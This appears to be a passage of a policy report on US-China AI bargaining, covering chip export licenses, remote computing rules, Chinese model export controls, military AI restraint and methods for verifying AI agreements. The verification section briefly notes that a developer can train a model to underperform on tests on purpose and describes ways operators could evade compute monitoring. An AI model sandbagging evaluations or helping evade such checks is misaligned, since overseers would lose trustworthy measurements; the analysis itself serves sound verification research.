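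In July, Kessler told Congress that exports to China were still "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that by mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips, a tenth of their allowance. Beijing imposed the main limit by issuing its own import licenses case by case. Most of each company's allowance has to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot power that many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

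Bessent blamed low sales on "a paucity of orders" from a country that was building its own chips. Nvidia's accounts suggest that he understated the demand, and that Chinese companies buy when their government lets them. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third fiscal quarter, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). That is only about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia announced for the quarter, but it would be about 80,000 chips if each sold for $30,000.

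On November 17, Nvidia's new management said the company would ship no more H200 chips to China. An export license allows a company to sell the chips but does not require it to, so Washington could now offer Beijing more licenses without any chips arriving. H200 licenses therefore give Washington very little to bargain with.

In the 2025 trade talks, Beijing also pressed for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and insisted that Washington lift its controls on chip design software, according to RANE, a risk analysis company. Huawei's best chips at the time could do more calculations than the H20, the weaker Nvidia chip then on sale in China, but moved data in and out of memory more slowly. Better memory would have helped China make its own chips. RANE expected Beijing to ask for chipmaking equipment next.

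These items would be a much bigger concession for Washington than the H200. A country that buys finished chips depends on the seller for the next generation, which the seller can withhold, but that leverage disappears once the country can make good chips itself.

### Computing power that Washington can withdraw

Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centers abroad. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data center is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit is a total processing performance of 12 million across linked data centers. This score combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 H200s would reach the limit, and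 each of the August deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent was about 13 times as large.

The rule also restricts shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

Chinese laboratories have reason to want this computing power, since few H200s have reached the mainland and McGuire expects Huawei to produce only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. China's commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures after BIS announced the rule. These facts don't show what share of their training the laboratories do abroad.

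Rented computing power also meets most of the political scientist William Norris's conditions for economic leverage, which China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, summarizes. The target must need the good more than the seller needs the sale, it must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price, and the concession demanded must be small enough for the target to accept. The H200 does badly on the second condition because Beijing is steering its companies toward Chinese chips. Rented computing power does better, at least until Chinese factories produce far more chips. Whether it meets the third condition would depend on what Washington asked for.

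Washington could also cut off access, as with the American cloud services that McGuire described. If a Chinese laboratory broke its promise to test a model before release, the Bureau of Industry and Security could cancel the license of the data center serving that laboratory.

American officials disagree about how much the controls are worth. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report from unnamed sources that Trump approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times while Lutnick, the commerce secretary, stalled them. Days later, BIS (2026) announced the new rule and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, therefore heads a department that helped write a restriction Beijing has protested. He has shown no interest in trading it. After Shenzhen he said with approval that "the remote access has been curtailed", according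 to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

### Chinese models abroad and American models in China

On October 16, Beijing proposed its own export controls. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of banned or license-only exports, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would ban the export of models trained on China's most sensitive data and of high-performance AI agents that serve national defense.

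The Chinese magazine 南风窗 reported in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) that an ordinary large model falls under the licensing rule if its training took at least 10^26 calculations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten most capable. Its owner would then need a license to transfer the technology to a foreign company or to install an unpublished version on servers abroad. Foreign customers could still use the model through an app or a programming interface, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

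Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks among the top ten but is exempt from the rule because DeepSeek has published its parameters. The open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are also exempt, although both have more than 2 trillion parameters. The rule does cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is just as large but private.

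The draft thus favors companies that publish their models over those that keep them private. Beijing's treatment of the AI agent company Manus suggests the same priority. Manus moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered both companies to cancel the sale. Beijing seems to want Chinese owners to keep the technology while as many foreigners as possible use it.

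A general ban on open-weight release would therefore be a major concession for Beijing. A limit covering only models with dangerous hacking ability would be a smaller one. The draft bans the export of AI techniques for generating malicious code and restricts AI-assisted searches for software flaws, so Chinese officials already regard hacking ability as dangerous. They could require companies to test for it before publishing a model, and check the results as part of the simplified licensing process. Only the few models that failed would have to stay private.

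It is less clear what Washington would give up for this. Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says people use them in cyberattacks, but AsiaOne quotes him naming the American lead, not Chinese restraint, as the best defense. The published results of the 2026 summits contain no American request for limits on open-weight models. Such a request would also be awkward for an administration that encourages open models at home.

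Access to American models is a poor subject for a trade because the two governments want opposite things. Washington wants Chinese companies to stop training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Beijing could order them to stop, but any company that relies on distillation would lose a way of improving its models.

Washington, in turn, has little access to offer. Anthropic and OpenAI choose not to sell their models in China, and Washington would have to persuade American companies to serve customers they suspect of copying their models. The November rule also abolished the export category for model weights, so Washington could hardly offer to relax that control. The Biden administration had created the category for private models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, and the Trump administration never enforced it.

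### What military restraint would cost each side

American forces have used AI in combat, so a limit on that use would affect them immediately. According to press reports, they used AI models in the 2026 operations in Venezuela and Iran, including to help choose targets in Iran. China has not fought a war since 1979, and the evidence about its armed forces comes mostly from parades, exhibitions and purchasing notices. These show drones meant to fly in swarms or beside crewed fighters, and software that helps commanders assess a battle and choose a plan, some of it built on commercial models such as DeepSeek's. This evidence shows more about what the armed forces want than about how well the systems work.

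The Pentagon has already given up one of the best AI models available rather than accept limits that it said it did not need. It banned Anthropic's Claude after the company insisted on guarantees about military use, as China Focus recounts. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was partly about who sets the limits, so the Pentagon might accept the same limits if a president set them.

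If both countries adopted the military-civilian swap's rule that a named commander must check the evidence behind an AI system's advice, it would slow American operations now but restrict China little before its next war. The Communist Party also already wants tight control over its commanders. Applying the limit to drones that choose their own targets would burden the two countries more evenly, because both armed forces are preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, in which jamming could cut drones off from their operators.

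A rule on checking evidence is therefore the military restraint that would be a bigger concession for Washington than for Beijing. Washington could trade it for a Chinese civilian restraint only if Beijing valued it highly, and there is little sign that it does. Xinhua left the understanding on military AI out of its account of the Shenzhen meeting. China also could not easily tell whether American commanders were following the rule, which makes it less valuable to Beijing.

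Neither government has recently accepted much military restraint in multilateral forums. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI in 2023. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, count 55 countries that endorse it, not including China. At the 2024 summit on responsible military AI (REAIM), Washington endorsed the final document and Beijing did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but neither the United States nor China did.

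American policy has hardened at the United Nations as well. Washington supported the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but voted against the 2025 version in committee, where 156 countries voted in favor. China abstained in 2023. In the separate Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, China has supported a ban on a narrow class of weapons, limited to those that nobody can stop once they have started. Such a ban would allow almost every drone that either country is building.

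These texts are not binding, so signing them would have required little of either government. The two governments may have had different reasons for refusing. Camp and Bachman note that Beijing gives the UN a larger role in AI governance than Washington does, and that the Trump administration seemed to be moving away from multilateral agreements. Bilateral texts avoid that dispute, which may be one reason the two presidents agreed on human involvement nine months after both governments declined to sign in Spain.

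### When a shared risk needs no payment

Neither government gains if a machine launches a nuclear weapon, whoever owns it, so both could agree to prevent this while giving up almost nothing. Charlie Andrade argues in the China Focus essay that this "mutual vulnerability" makes a warning channel for military AI incidents self-enforcing, and that the channel would need only one official with enough authority on each side. On this view, Washington should not make concessions to get Chinese cooperation against shared dangers, because Beijing already wants to cooperate.

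The objection holds for nuclear command and for most of what an incident channel does. For civilian models, it depends on whom an accident or attack would harm. Suppose a Chinese safeguard costs China 3, protects China from harm worth 5 and protects the United States from harm worth 4. China gains 2 by adopting it alone, so the United States need not offer anything in return. If the safeguard protects China from harm worth only 2, China loses 1 by adopting it. Both countries then gain if the United States offers a concession that is worth more than 1 to China and costs the United States less than 4.

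Testing a model for loss of control probably belongs to the first case, since losing control would first endanger the company that built the model and the city around it. Holding back an open-weight model that is good at hacking may belong to the second if, as Mallaby expects, most of the damage would be in Western countries.

Beijing has an incentive to describe every safeguard as a concession, so that it can ask for something in return. The *Qiushi* essay on AI escaping human control makes that harder, because it tells officials that the danger threatens China too. If Washington took the essay at face value, it would offer less.

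### Which packages offer both sides something

The table shows how far the two governments' priorities differ on each item.

| Item | What Washington wants and could concede | What Beijing wants and could concede | Room for a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Wants to keep China behind; could license some rented computing power | Wants memory, chipmaking tools and computing power; H200s matter less | Some, over rented computing power |
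| Open-weight models | Wants fewer Chinese models that can hack; could offer little of its own in return | Wants its models in use worldwide; could hold back the few best at hacking | Some, if Washington pays with another item |
| Access to American models | Wants an end to distillation; has little access to offer | Its companies want what American models produce | Almost none |
| AI in conventional operations | Wants freedom to use it now | Wants freedom to build it | Little |
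| AI in nuclear command | Wants a human decision | Wants a human decision | None needed |

The chips-for-safety deal has the clearest gains for both sides, but only if it differs from the usual proposal to export better chips. Beijing distrusts American supplies and wants to protect Huawei, and Washington would have no control over the chips once they arrived. A better deal would license overseas data centers to serve registered Chinese laboratories in return for tests of their models' hacking abilities before release. Chinese companies would get computing power that they cannot quickly replace, and Beijing would give up the release of a few models. Washington would get protection that its lead in AI does not provide, since criminals can use a Chinese model even if an American one is better.

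Each side has a serious reason to refuse. Washington would be helping Chinese laboratories train stronger models on the rented chips, and the Chinese armed forces could use those models too. Beijing would have to let its laboratories depend on a service that Washington could cut off, after years of telling them to avoid such dependence. The two governments' priorities differ enough to make the exchange possible, but each government's fear of the other may outweigh its gains.

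The evidence for the military-civilian swap is much weaker. Washington would give up something its armed forces have fought to keep, and Beijing has not shown that it wants that concession. In the reversed swap, Beijing would publish a rule on human control, a small concession because Xi already says that AI must remain under human control. Washington would get only that published rule, and Trump would have to accept the kind of guardrails on American companies that he resisted in September.

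An umbrella agreement would cover issues on which the two governments already agree and need no trade, such as nuclear command. It would also cover issues on which they want the same advantage, such as the outputs of American models, but would offer no trade on them. Its main use would be to put the exchange of computing power for hacking tests alongside commitments that each side would make without a concession from the other. Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami two months before existing data centers need new licenses, so Washington still has time to decide whether to grant the licenses unconditionally, refuse them, or ask for something in return.

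## Whether civilian and military restraint can be checked

A deal that trades rented computing power for tests of Chinese models is worth having only if Washington can check that the laboratories ran the tests honestly. A military-civilian swap would also require checking how commanders make decisions. Researchers have developed methods for checking the civilian half of such deals, some of which are usable now. The military half is much harder to check because commanders make those decisions inside command posts.

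### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, yet states have managed to limit some of these technologies and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) traces much of the difference to two features of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

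Cheating is harder to detect when the civilian and military uses of a technology are hard to tell apart. A battleship has heavy guns and armor, so the naval powers of 1922 and 1930 could limit each other's tonnage and rely on intelligence instead of inspections. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors inside the plants.

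Inspection is riskier for the state that admits the inspectors when a technology is closely integrated with other military and industrial activity. Nuclear plants are isolated from most such activity, so an inspector learns little about anything else. An inspector at a drone factory might learn the weak points of other military drones, or copy a power system that the company sells commercially.

| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart |
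|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from weapons, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed, and in one of them Moscow repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. Five of the technologies were both widely used in the civilian and military sectors and hard to identify as one or the other. Of these,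 only biotechnology became the subject of a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

AI is not among the study's 24 technologies, because the study covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not technologies that improve other equipment. But Vaynman and Volpe forecast that AI will fall into the same category, which they call the "dead zone". Any sign of a military purpose would be buried in a system's code, and a government that let a rival inspect its code might expose many other military and commercial systems.

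The forecast treats AI as one thing, but the difficulty varies between stages of development. Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) applies the same scheme to large general-purpose models. A finished model is very hard to classify as civilian or military, since one that helps doctors make diagnoses could be adapted for treating battlefield casualties. Hickey thinks computing power offers the best chance of telling the two uses apart, though the same chips can simulate the climate or a military campaign.

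If a rule applied to every large training run, inspectors would not need to tell military models from civilian ones. They would have to find the chips and measure how much computing they did. But the armed forces would have to open their data centers to the same inspection, because otherwise a government could train a forbidden model there.

### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states seldom give inspectors unlimited access, even though doing so could in principle always prove their compliance. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the other side a military advantage. Suppose inspectors need a 60% chance of catching a violation, and the most intrusive inspections a state can safely accept would give them 40%. Then no agreement is possible, even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race. If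 inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always agree on some level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat.

Iraq is their clearest case. It hid parts of its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War but had suspended the programs by 1996. It kept obstructing inspections because Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

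Inspections conflict less with secrecy where private companies own the sites and no other secrets are nearby. Companies own most large AI data centers in both countries, which helps, but the data centers hold model parameters and code that both governments want to protect. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to do more harm to a state that controls its press and conceals much of its public life, so Beijing would probably accept fewer of them than Washington would.

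### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides civilian verification into four tasks: confirming that models came from the training their owners declared, confirming the results of tests on them, accounting for the use of known data centers, and checking for hidden ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long many of the methods would take to develop. It assumes that the United States and China are checking each other and that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to avoid discovery.

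In less than a year, governments could start using simple methods to find chips. Each would declare its data centers, and inspectors would count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a register and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says that inspections are usable now, but that they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

A chip could also prove its location remotely. Servers in known places would send it a signal and time the reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another computer answer instead. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that this method would take two to four years. Another option is to seal existing chips in boxes that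 destroy the chips if anyone tampers with them. Scher and Thiergart thought the boxes would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (September 2026) still classed locating chips by signal delay as a novel method. It proposes using such checks first to enforce export controls, as a trial for wider agreements. That approach would suit a deal on rented computing power, because Washington could require audits of a data center's Chinese customers as a condition of the center's license, without sending inspectors to China.

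Hidden data centers are the weak point in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure a site's size in H100s, an older Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so analysts can usually find it in satellite images. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

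Sales records help narrow the gap. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. New chips are easier to track because a few companies make almost all the advanced processors, the fast memory and the machines that print the circuits. But inspectors would have to enter the factories that make Huawei's chips, since they can learn little about those chips from foreign companies' sales.

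### Checking what the chips do

Many proposed rules limit the total number of calculations used to train a model. Inspectors cannot easily see that number, but they can use the number of chips in a cluster, their speed and the time elapsed to work out the most calculations it could have done. The operator then has to account for enough of that capacity to show that the rest could not have trained a model over the limit.

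Suppose the limit is 10^26 calculations and a cluster could have done 5 × 10^26 in six months. If inspectors confirm that 4.5 × 10^26 went to answering customers' questions, only 0.5 × 10^26 is left, so the operator cannot have exceeded the limit. But chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so an operator could overstate how many calculations the declared work needed. If it needed only 3 × 10^26, the cluster could have done 2 × 10^26 other calculations, twice the limit.

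Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to confirm an operator's account:

| Method | How it works | Time needed, as of late 2024 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating samples | Inspectors rerun small parts of the declared work and compare the results | 1 to 5 years | Needs a data center that both governments trust with secret code |
| Slow connections | Groups of, say, 128 chips get only slow links to other groups, which is enough for text chatbots but not for large training runs | Under 1 year | New training methods may need less communication |
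| Power and activity readings | Sensors record how hard the chips work | Under 1 year | An operator could disguise training by running it about 20% slower |
| Readings with a baseline | Inspectors briefly see the code, record its normal readings and look for changes | Under 2 years | Somebody has to show the inspectors the code |

Slow connections look like the best option for an early agreement because inspectors can check the cables without reading any code. However, slow connections would hinder some legitimate work, such as generating video.

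Baker and colleagues recommend using six independent verification methods at once, so that a cheater has to defeat all of them: security features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using the last three with little preparation, but these would probably work unevenly because they depend on whether employees stay loyal to the people who are cheating. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers. Cheaters could probably get around the three technical methods until engineers solve a long list of research problems.

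One of those problems is that each government would suspect the other of tampering with the monitoring hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a partial solution, a way to record the traffic between a cluster and the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to work out from this record whether the cluster had obeyed the rules.

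### Matching the tested model to the released one

A company could pass a hacking test with one model and release another. To prevent this, testers can compute a hash of the tested model's parameters, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the released model's hash.

For a model that stays on a company's servers, both computations have to take place in a protected part of the chip, where the owner cannot interfere and the testers cannot steal the model. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this was one to four years away. They noted that Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, and that nobody had tested it enough to rely on it against a determined government.

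An open-weight model is much easier to check. Anyone can download it, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one recorded at the test. American testers could also run the hacking test themselves to check the official result. But they would discover any cheating only after the model was released, so these checks can deter cheating but can't prevent the harm if it happens.

Repeating the test would not catch everything. A developer can train a model to do badly on purpose, and users may later find ways to bring out abilities that testers missed. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to show that tests have revealed everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

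### The November 2025 draft treaty

Aaron Scher and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, combined many of these methods in a draft treaty that is far stricter than any of the linked deals. They want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would sit on the treaty's executive council and accept the same limits.

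The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, so the ban would cover models of that size. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The cap is so low because training time falls as chips are added. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second in training. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 calculations, but 1,000 would need 23 days and 10,000 a little over two days. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips but usually miss one with 1,000, so the treaty depends on locating nearly every chip rather than on detecting data centers from above.

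A higher limit would be easier to enforce. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only training runs above 10^27 operations, which would take a hidden site with 10,000 H100s more than six years. But the higher limit would allow models trained with 250 times as much computing as DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues would consider far too dangerous.

Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, matching a model that once took 10^24 calculations would take less than 4 × 10^22. They would therefore restrict research too, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier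 AI Research* (2026) explores how to verify such restrictions and warns that this work could also help people evade them.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American lead and that neither government yet has the will to sign it. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Why a rule that a human must decide is hard to observe

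The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, concerns who makes a decision. A missile launch looks the same from outside whether an officer or software made the decision. On many systems the difference may be a software setting, which a commander could change in seconds after an inspector left.

Records of who approved each strike would help only a little, because a government could edit them. Unedited records would reveal to a rival which sensors the government's commanders trusted and how quickly they reacted, which is the kind of information that Coe and Vaynman expect states to protect. Even a complete and accurate record would show only that an officer pressed a button, not whether the officer had read the evidence.

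The methods for checking civilian restraint do not work for military uses of AI. Baker and colleagues designed theirs for thousands of chips running for months. Scher and Thiergart note that dozens or a few hundred chips can run a trained model efficiently, and a drone carries its own small processor. An army could therefore comply with every limit on training and still let AI make its decisions.

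### What outsiders could observe instead

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit behavior where they cannot verify limits on technology, and watch the effects of the other side's actions. But governments could then respond only after the damage is done.

They could also count equipment. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and a 1990 treaty capped combat aircraft and armored vehicles in Europe, with limits on when and where inspectors could go. Hickey suggests limiting particular weapon platforms, using the 1987 treaty as a model. Washington and Beijing could cap the number of large armed drone ships, for example, whatever software they ran, and satellites could count the ships in port. But the ships allowed under the cap could still be fully autonomous, both sides would give up some ships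 that people control remotely, and the count would miss small drones. Vaynman and Volpe found no agreement on drones after 2006, as cheap commercial ones spread.

Exercises would give better evidence about whether people or machines decide to attack. If one side jammed its own radio links in an exercise and its drones kept choosing and attacking targets, nobody was approving those attacks. The other side's ships and aircraft might detect this by monitoring radio signals. A government could avoid detection by testing such drones only in simulation, but it would then go to war with weapons it had not tested in the field.

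Governments can easily read each other's published military doctrine, but commanders may not follow it. Under a US Defense Department directive, the people who command and operate weapons must apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The text doesn't prove that they do, but Beijing would notice if Washington deleted the phrase. If the swap were reversed and Beijing published a rule for its own commanders, Washington would get the same limited evidence.

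Incident reports would test a rule in the cases where it mattered most. If a drone ship hit another country's vessel, governments could use the incident channel to ask who had been in control, and each could compare the answer with its own sensor records. The owner could still lie, and outsiders may learn more from the press, as they did when CNN reported the mistaken analysis of the Chinese cargo ship. A similar mistake in the Chinese armed forces would be less likely to reach the press, so Beijing can probably monitor American compliance more easily than Washington can monitor China's.

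### Whether linkage can make up for weak checks

A state that is unlikely to be caught may still comply if it has enough to lose. Suppose the military accord is the one that is hard to monitor, and a state gains 10 by cheating on it once. In the repeated game used in the earlier examples, an accord's value is the total benefit it would bring in future years. Let that value be 8 for the military accord and 16 for the civilian one.

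If discovery ends only the military accord, the cheater gains 10 and loses at most 8, so even certain detection would not deter cheating. If discovery ends both accords, the cheater loses 24, and the expected loss exceeds the gain once the chance of detection is above about 42%.

Linkage can therefore replace some inspection. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it reduces the monitoring a deal needs, which matters most where a state cannot safely accept more. If the military accord were worth 12 instead of 8, it would need an 83% chance of detection on its own and 36% if linked to the civilian accord.

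The 42% figure rests on several assumptions, and relaxing any one of them raises it.

| Assumption | Expected loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery ends only the military accord | 8 | No chance is high enough |
| Discovery ends both accords at once | 24 | 42% |
| Discovery comes two years late | 15.4 | 65% |
| The other side punishes only half the breaches it discovers | 12 | 83% |
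| Each accord has a 10% yearly risk of ending through a false alarm | 11 | 90% |

At the earlier discount factor of 0.8, a two-year delay in detection shrinks the loss from 24 to 15.4, and after a four-year delay even certain detection would not be enough to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman's model is more favorable to an agreement because it assumes that a state's new weapons become visible as soon as its secret effort succeeds. But a change in who approves a strike might stay hidden until a war.

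Punishment is uncertain because it also hurts the side that punishes. If Washington caught Beijing breaking the military rule and withdrew computing licenses in response, it would probably lose hacking tests that were working well. It might therefore overlook the breach, especially if the evidence was ambiguous or came from a source it didn't want to reveal. In autumn 2026, both governments kept the AI talks separate from a dispute over chips, which gives little reason to expect automatic punishment.

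False alarms do the most damage, but Coe and Vaynman's model leaves them out. It assumes that monitors can miss cheating but never report it when there is none. That assumption is optimistic for a rule on human decisions, because a software fault and a deliberate violation could look the same.

The calculation also assumes a gain of 10 from cheating. In a war over Taiwan, a government might expect faster decisions to be worth more than 24, and then it would not be deterred even if it were certain to be caught and lose both accords. The accords also have to be worth 24 to the side that is tempted to cheat. Computing licenses could supply much of that value for Beijing, but Washington would be granting them, so it would have to value something else in the accords.

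Nobody has published an estimate of the chance of catching a breach of a human-decision rule. Several weak methods together might reach the threshold. If listening in on military exercises had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and leaks or defectors had an independent 20% chance, together they would have a 44% chance of exposing it. That would just meet the threshold under the simplest assumptions but fall short in every other linked case in the table.

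## Linked bargains that were concluded

Governments have combined unrelated issues in one bargain for at least two centuries, and researchers have used that record to test whether linking issues helps governments agree. The best statistical evidence comes from military alliances and farm trade. Linked bargains between rivals are rarer. Those most like an AI deal are a 1922 naval settlement, a series of US-China exchanges over weapons exports in the 1990s, and the two countries' October 2025 trade truce.

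### Trade offers in alliance talks

Talks that fail leave no treaty behind, so a researcher who studies only signed agreements cannot tell whether linkage made agreement more likely. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast, 2012) adds collapsed alliance talks to a database of signed alliances. The full collection, described in *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013), covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not. One side made an economic offer in 20 of the negotiations, trade in 12 and aid in 8. In 1816, for example, Spain asked for British help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain wanted Spain to open the colonies to trade in return, and Spain refused.

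A raw comparison of talks with and without such offers could mislead, because governments may save their offers for talks that are already going well or are about to fail. Poast therefore matched each negotiation in which one side offered trade with a similar one in which nobody did, and compared how often the two groups reached agreement. He judged similarity by features such as the number of states, whether they shared borders, the size of the smallest army and whether a major crisis was under way. Matching cannot correct for anything historians did not record, such as how badly each government wanted the alliance.

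Poast estimated that an offer of trade cooperation raised the chance of an alliance by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945. Historians have probably missed some offers made in talks that failed, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. After he allowed for this, the effect was at most 23 points. He also studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals and whose allies are often tempted to abandon them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded less often than those in other alliances, and their allies broke the terms less often.

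Between 1815 and 1859, by contrast, an offer of trade lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. Poast warns that this sample is very small, and with only 12 trade offers in 130 years, a few unusual talks could have shaped either result. He argues that governments did not yet think trade agreements were worth much. That changed in 1860, when Britain and France signed the first major free trade treaty between European powers. If he is right, a linked offer helps only when the other side wants what is on offer. Beijing has left most of the American licenses for H200 chips unused, so they seem closer to the trade offers made before 1860, which governments did not value much.

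### Rice, fish and the all-or-nothing package

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American efforts to open farm markets in Japan and Europe between 1970 and 1999. Farmers there were well organized and usually got their way. She found that Japan and Europe conceded more when the talks combined farm and industrial goods in a package they had to accept or reject as a whole.

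Her earlier working paper, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), estimates the size of the effect from 267 cases, 153 with Japan and 114 with Europe. It scores each case from 0, for talks on farm goods alone, to 3, for a binding package. Moving from 0 to 3 raised the chance of a major market opening by 70 percentage points in Japan and 41 in Europe. The most severe American threats raised the chance by 38 points in Japan and had no significant effect in Europe.

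Two trade negotiations show how linkage worked in Japan's case. In December 1991 the head of the GATT, the world trade body, proposed a draft under which governments would conclude the Uruguay Round in all sectors together. Japan's exporters had much to gain from the industrial part, so their association endorsed the draft at once and pressed the government to make concessions on farming. Japan then ended its ban on rice imports. In 1998 the Asia-Pacific economies also discussed several sectors at once, but each government could settle them at its own pace. Japanese business stayed largely silent, and Tokyo refused even a small concession on fish.

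The figures probably overstate the effect of linkage alone. Many of the top-scoring cases came from the Uruguay Round, and other features of that round may have helped. But the contrast between rice and fish is evidence against a loose umbrella agreement, in which each government could sign the parts it liked and leave the rest for later.

### How far allies and trading partners resemble rivals

Alliances can resemble bargains between rivals. States also sign them to manage conflicts with one another, "precisely because they do not like each other very much" (*Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, 2026). Russia has joined 157 alliances since 1815, more than any other country, and has fought several of its former partners.

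The bigger difference is in the effect of the inducement. When a government gives an ally better terms of trade, the ally grows richer and the alliance stronger. If Washington licensed computing power to a Chinese laboratory, it would strengthen the country it is trying to stay ahead of. A government therefore gives up more by making such an offer to a rival than to an ally, which leaves less room for a deal.

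The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that offering a linked concession in a crisis can also backfire, because the government may look weak and invite further demands. Economic offers were rare in Poast's data, which fits Morrow's argument, but Poast attributes their rarity to political and bureaucratic burdens at home.

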